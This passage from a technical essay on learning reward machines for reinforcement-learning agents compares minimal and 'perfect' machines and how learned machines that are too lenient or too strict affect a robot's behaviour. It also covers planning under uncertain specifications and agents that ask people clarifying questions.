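In the cookie domain, a hallway connects three rooms. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. Pressing it before eating the cookie removes that cookie and puts a new one in a random room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines for this task:

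- The first gives 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. Eating a cookie is one of the recorded events, so a single state is enough, and the machine stores nothing about the past.
- The second has three states, which tell the agent to press the button, to try the blue room, or to go to the green room because the blue one was empty.
- The third has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

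All three machines give the same rewards. A learner that minimizes the number of states returns the first, which doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which rooms it has searched. The second machine is enough for an optimal policy, but searching for machines like it would require finding the best policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues consider too much computation.

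They therefore look for a machine like the third, which they call perfect. A machine is perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. They prove that the best policy for a perfect machine is also the best policy for the environment. Such a machine exists whenever the agent can have only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state.

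Predicting full observations would be expensive if they were images, so the learner predicts only which high-level events can come next. The user sets a maximum number of states, and within that limit the learner minimises

the sum, over all steps in the traces, of log |N(u, σ)|,

where *u* is the machine's state, σ is the set of events just recorded, and N(u, σ) is the set of event combinations that ever followed σ in that state. A machine scores well if few things can happen next.

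With the one-state machine, an agent about to leave the hallway may next enter the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. These five possibilities add log 5, or about 1.61. If the machine's state shows that the cookie is in the green room, only three possibilities remain, and they add log 3, or about 1.10. The extra states are justified because they rule out events, although they do not change any reward.

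The score has no penalty for size, so the state limit has to prevent overfitting. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' results for the cookie domain, raising the limit from five states to ten cut the best average score from 12.6 to 6.5 with 1,000 steps of experience, but only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7 with a million. We would expect this if four states are enough and the additional ones mostly fit chance patterns in small samples. In a second environment, where a symbol and an arrow tell the agent where to go, raising the limit still reduced the score by about 9 per cent with a million steps, so that task probably needs more than five states.

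Toro Icarte and colleagues tried four ways to find the best machine on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. Two were exact solvers, for mixed integer linear programming and constraint programming. The others were local search, which changes one transition at a time and restarts when it gets stuck, and tabu search, which keeps a list of recent machines to avoid returning to them. Counting ties, local search found the best score on 85 problems, constraint programming on 60, linear programming on 38 and tabu search on 28. The exact solvers did well on small samples, but local search was better on large ones.

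They then trained agents in the cookie domain, the symbol task and a third environment, where the agent has to find two keys to reach coffee. With local search, the median agent over 30 runs reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol task. In the two-key task, the result depended more on how the agent used the machine. A method that learned separate action values for each machine state did much better than one that gave the state to a single network as an extra input. Four standard deep learning methods made little progress in any environment, even though the comparison used the best of their runs at each point.

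The experiments do not show how often the learner found the four-state machine, or how many states its machines had. The criterion can also miss a useful state. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a counterexample in which an unseen force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. A perfect machine needs two states, one for force on and one for force off. But the button changes only how likely each event is, not which events are possible, so the second state doesn't improve the score.

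The cookie domain is a convincing argument against using the smallest reward machine as an agent's memory, but a weaker one against using it to infer a task. The one-state machine correctly describes the task, which is to eat cookies, but lacks information about where the cookie is. Shehab and colleagues similarly distinguish memory that an agent needs because it cannot see everything from memory that it needs because the task has several stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues themselves accept the fewest-states rule for environments that the agent can fully observe.

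### What a recovery rate would require

The experiments in the table do not give a recovery rate for fewest-states learners that see only rewards. The one confirmed match on attainable traces, in Xu and colleagues' driving task, came from a state-merging heuristic, not an exact search for the fewest states.

Researchers could calculate a recovery rate from runs they already do. For each run, they would need to report the final number of states, the number of traces used, and whether the learned machine agrees with the designed one on every attainable trace. They should also repeat the comparison on maps that test conditions missing from the training map, such as a map where the agent can continue after stepping on a decoration. If several machines of the same size fit the traces, researchers should report how many there are, or at least how the solver chose one. Otherwise, a match may reflect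 the solver's default rather than the fewest-states rule.

Ten runs per task are too few to estimate the recovery rate precisely. Even if all ten recovered the designed machine, the true rate could be as low as 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 30 successes in 30 runs, the lower limit would be about 90 per cent. More runs would narrow the range for each task, but estimating a general rate would require many more designed tasks, including some with prohibitions and some that allow steps to be done in several orders.

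## What the tie-breaker does to an agent's behaviour

Every wrong machine counts equally as a failure in a recovery rate, but people in the office would care whether the robot tramples their plants or takes a needless detour. The two errors also last for different lengths of time, because the machine an agent follows affects where the agent goes and therefore which traces the learner receives next.

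### While the agent still receives the true reward

Suppose an agent runs the loop of Xu and colleagues, which infers a new machine when the rewards contradict the old one. Episodes start in different places, so plants sometimes stand on the way to the coffee machine and sometimes on the way from it to the office. The learner has returned a two-state reward machine that ignores plants. One possible run goes as follows:

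1. The agent gets coffee, tramples a plant, enters the office and receives nothing. Two states are still enough if trampling a plant counts as losing the coffee.
2. If the new machine ignores plants before the coffee, the agent tramples one on the way there, makes the delivery and again receives nothing. The only two-state machines that still fit treat trampling a plant at the start as equivalent to fetching coffee.
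3. The agent tramples a plant, goes straight to the office and receives nothing. No two-state machine fits any more, so the learner adds a third state.

The agent loses three plants in that run, and it may take more than that to make the failure permanent. The agent could also repeat a mistake while the learner waits for a batch of episodes to end. However, it updates the value of each action it takes with the reward it actually receives, so the estimated value of the bad route starts to fall before the machine changes.

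Suppose a restrictive learner has returned the four-state machine that accepts only *co*, and the shortest way to the coffee machine passes through the office. The intended task allows this route, but the learned machine treats an early visit to the office as an irreversible failure. The agent therefore walks around the office, delivers the coffee and receives the reward that the learned machine predicts, so none of these episodes contradicts it.

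The agent would have to enter the office by accident and then deliver coffee to expose the error, even though the machine predicts no reward for doing so. Xu and colleagues prove that this will happen eventually, because exploration gives every available action a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, each move has a probability of at least 2.5 per cent. If entering the office takes three particular moves in a row, the probability of making them by accident can be as low as one in 64,000, and the agent still has to complete the delivery.

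This reverses the pattern in language learning, where further examples correct a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. A language learner receives examples regardless of what it has guessed, but the agent produces its own traces and mostly repeats behaviour that its machine rewards. The agent therefore soon tests a lenient error on its route but rarely tests a strict one.

### How often an error has to appear

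When sensors are noisy, one contradiction is not enough to justify a new machine. Parac and colleagues give each episode an error of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the machine assigns to the episode's true outcome (success, failure or unfinished). Their method infers a new machine when the average error since it last inferred one exceeds 0.6.

If *q* is 1 per cent in episodes that the machine gets wrong and nearly 100 per cent in the others, about 13 per cent of episodes have to go wrong before the average error reaches the threshold. A lenient machine whose best route crosses a decoration reaches the threshold quickly. A strict machine that errs only in one exploratory episode in a hundred has an average error of 0.046, so the learner keeps it.

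Their outcome labels do make some strict errors easier to detect, but only if the agent enters a state that the learned machine treats as final. The method then ends the episode and compares the machine's label with the environment's. If the environment's label is "unfinished", the machine's error is large and can be detected without a lucky delivery.

Sensor errors can also push the correction in the wrong direction. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, faulty sensors report an obstacle on the square with the coffee machine. The agent makes a proper delivery and receives a reward of 1, but the recorded trace includes an obstacle. The correct machine would predict no reward for that trace, so the learner would reject that machine and treat the delivery as evidence that obstacles are harmless.

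### After the engineer freezes the machine

Suppose an engineer now installs the learned machine in a robot that no longer receives the true reward. If the robot continues to train, the machine supplies its rewards. A lenient machine gives 1 for every delivery over a trampled plant, which strengthens the habit, and nothing in the robot's experience corrects the error. A robot with a strict machine keeps taking its unnecessary detour for the same reason. Over 1,000 deliveries on this route, either robot could repeat its error 1,000 times.

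Data from the end of training may do little to reveal a problem. Parac and colleagues observe that traces from an agent exploiting a learned machine concentrate on near-optimal paths. The agent may record only successes along one path, with no failures or unfinished episodes.

Their remedy is to generate extra examples from the machine's paths to success and failure. These include every subsequence of the events on each path, labelled by running it through the machine. For the intended coffee machine, this gives *co* as a success, *c* and *o* as unfinished, and *d* and *cd* as failures. In their experiments, they gave each generated example a quarter of the weight of one from a recorded trace.

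The remedy helps a learner keep a prohibition it has already found, but it cannot add a missing one. The machine that ignores plants generates only *co*, *c* and *o*, none of which involves a plant. The remedy can also preserve a rule that is too strict. If a machine wrongly treats an early visit to the office as a failure, it generates *o* as a failed trace, which then counts against the correction.

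### When a shortcut is worth the risk

How bad the two errors are depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a prohibition is real, *h* the harm from breaking it and *g* the gain from the shortcut. On average, the shortcut is worth *g* − *p*·*h*, so the agent should take it only when *p*·*h* < *g*.

If trampling a plant loses 50 units and the shortcut saves 1, the agent should take the detour whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. Wrongly taking the shortcut loses 49 units, while wrongly avoiding it loses 1. If *p* is one in 1,000, the agent should take the shortcut, because the detour would lose 1 unit per delivery to prevent an average loss of 0.05.

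A tie-breaker that returns one machine sets *p* to 0 or 1 before anyone has considered *h*. Keeping all the tied machines gives a less extreme probability, but it may not be a good one. As in the earlier vote, equal weights on the 1,458 smallest machines for the coffee task give a 56 per cent probability that trampling a plant on the way ruins the delivery, and the same probability that a second coffee does. The engineer has to distinguish harm from harmless variation, through a better prior or through *h*.

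A reward machine may not express *h* well either. If failure gives zero reward, an agent that breaks a rule can lose no more than the reward for the task. Parac and colleagues give 1 for success and −1 for any dead end, so trampling a plant and flooding an office would get the same penalty.

### Planning with several specifications

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give an agent a probability distribution over temporal-logic formulas instead of a single formula. They compare four criteria for acting on it:

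- **Most likely:** satisfy the formula with the highest probability and ignore the rest.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** add the probabilities of the formulas that the behaviour satisfies, subtract those of the formulas it violates, and maximise the result.
- **Chance-constrained:** keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then apply the minimum-regret score to those.

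In the coffee task, suppose the formula that ignores plants has a probability of 0.7 and the one that forbids trampling them has 0.3. The most-likely criterion permits the shortcut over the plants. Under minimum regret, a delivery over the plants scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a delivery that avoids them satisfies both formulas and scores 1. If each extra step reduces the value of a reward by 5 per cent, the agent will take a detour of up to 17 steps to avoid the plants, even though the prohibition is probably not part of the task.

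Shah and colleagues first tested the criteria in a small environment with a start, three places to visit and one place to avoid. They used three formulas, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. All three forbade the dangerous place, but each required a different visit. The most-likely agent always made the visit required by the most probable formula, but not necessarily the other two. Maximum coverage and minimum regret led the agent to make all three visits. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained agent dropped the least probable formula and reliably made the visits required by the other two.

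The criteria can also conflict when no behaviour satisfies every formula. In another test, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbade a place that a third, with probability 0.8, required the agent to visit. The agent satisfied the two improbable formulas under maximum coverage and the probable one under minimum regret. Counting satisfied formulas is therefore a poor way to choose behaviour if a learner can split one idea into several similar formulas.

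In a larger experiment, a robot arm had to place eight objects on a dinner table. Three of them formed a stack and had to be placed in a fixed order, which left 6,720 valid orders for all eight. A distribution learned from 30 demonstrations contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
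|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the agent that followed it broke the true specification in half of its simulated runs. This is strong evidence against acting on one formula when others remain plausible, although the most likely formula may not have been the smallest. The agent restricted to three formulas broke the rules in only 13 runs, even though the cut-off had removed the true formula, so considering several wrong formulas together can still protect an agent from the errors of each.

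Caution reduced the variety of behaviour. The minimum-regret agent used fewer than a third of the valid orders, while the chance-constrained agent with δ = 0.1 used more than twice as many with only two more violations. Variety is useful because a robot that knows several orders can continue when it can't see one of the objects. Planning with fewer formulas also takes less computation. The automaton for all 25 formulas had 3,025 states, compared with 449 for the four most probable.

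### Asking a person

An agent can also avoid the choice by asking. Suppose the answer is always correct and *h* is greater than *g*. Asking is worth (1 − *p*)·*g* to an agent that would otherwise take the detour, because the answer sometimes lets it take the shortcut, and *p*·(*h* − *g*) to one that would otherwise take the shortcut, because the answer sometimes prevents harm. With the values above, asking is worth the most when *p* is 2 per cent, at 0.98 units per delivery. A learner that has set *p* to 0 or 1 will calculate that asking is worth nothing.

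The robot in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* asks a question by performing the task in the way whose probability of being acceptable, under its current distribution, is closest to 50 per cent. This is a good way to learn about the task, but it ignores how bad a mistake would be. If trampling a plant is 50 times as bad as taking the detour, asking about a 2 per cent risk is worth almost twice as much as asking about an even chance. The robot would also have to trample a plant to find out whether it may.

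The paper's simulations compared learners that saw two demonstrations and then asked one to six questions with learners that saw only demonstrations, matched to the first group's total of demonstrations and questions. The demonstration-only learners inferred formulas further from the true task but were about as confident, possibly because repeated demonstrations of one behaviour made overly strict formulas look probable. This is direct evidence that a restrictive learner can become confident in a rule that nobody intended.

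In a study with 27 people, each participant gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. The robot then set the table correctly in every test, even when its most probable formula did not match the true one. The formulas matched for 14 of the 21 people who taught a task using all the objects, but for only two of the six who taught a task with optional cutlery and a forbidden plate.

Roy and Huang avoid harmful demonstrations by having the learner ask the user about a written trace. In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner asks about two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user's rejection eliminates a formula that permits this trace. If the user also explains that a delivery must follow a pickup, the learner needs 16 labels instead of 20. Across their experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions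 by up to 16 per cent. With incorrect hints, the learner could still find the task if it used them only to decide which formulas to consider first.

The learner can ask fewer questions by restricting them to traces that are possible in the current environment. In a building without plants, however, it would then never ask about them. An engineer who plans to move the robot elsewhere should allow questions about events that cannot yet occur.

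Other recent methods have the agent ask questions when an instruction or a plan leaves several options open. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) treats a task as underspecified when some solutions that fit the stated requirements are unacceptable, and has the agent ask questions to narrow down the solutions. The robot in *TATIC* (2026) checks whether its planner allows one or two next targets. If it allows two, the robot compares their costs and uses an uncertainty threshold to decide whether to ask. This kind of check cannot reveal a missing prohibition if the planner works from a single machine that ignores plants, because the planner will detect no ambiguity.

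A person's silence about plants may also be weak evidence of whether the plants matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Suppose a prohibition has an initial probability of 50 per cent. Silence lowers that to 9 per cent if people would mention a real prohibition nine times in ten, but only to 47 per cent if they would mention it one time in ten.

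### The case for each default

A defender of the smallest machine can reply that most early violations happen in a simulator, where trampling a plant harms nobody and the failure gives the learner information it needs. A strict agent may never collect that information and may also be useless outside training. In OfficeWorld, the most restrictive four-state machine learned from *co* forbids collecting mail, visiting any of the four marked places and stepping on decorations, but only the rule about decorations belongs to the intended task. A robot that follows this machine will never deliver the coffee if every route to the office passes through a marked place.

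This defence is convincing for training in a simulator if the simulator contains the relevant hazards and the agent receives the true reward. It doesn't justify deploying the same machine without that reward, where the next counterexample may harm a person or damage a plant.

One argument for the restrictive machine is that a person can correct its needless caution by demonstrating one harmless variation, which the next machine must accept. Correcting a lenient machine requires a failed trace or an explicit prohibition, and the failure may already have caused harm. But the owner has to notice the caution first. They will probably notice a robot that stops in the corridor, but may not notice one that delivers every coffee by a slightly longer route.
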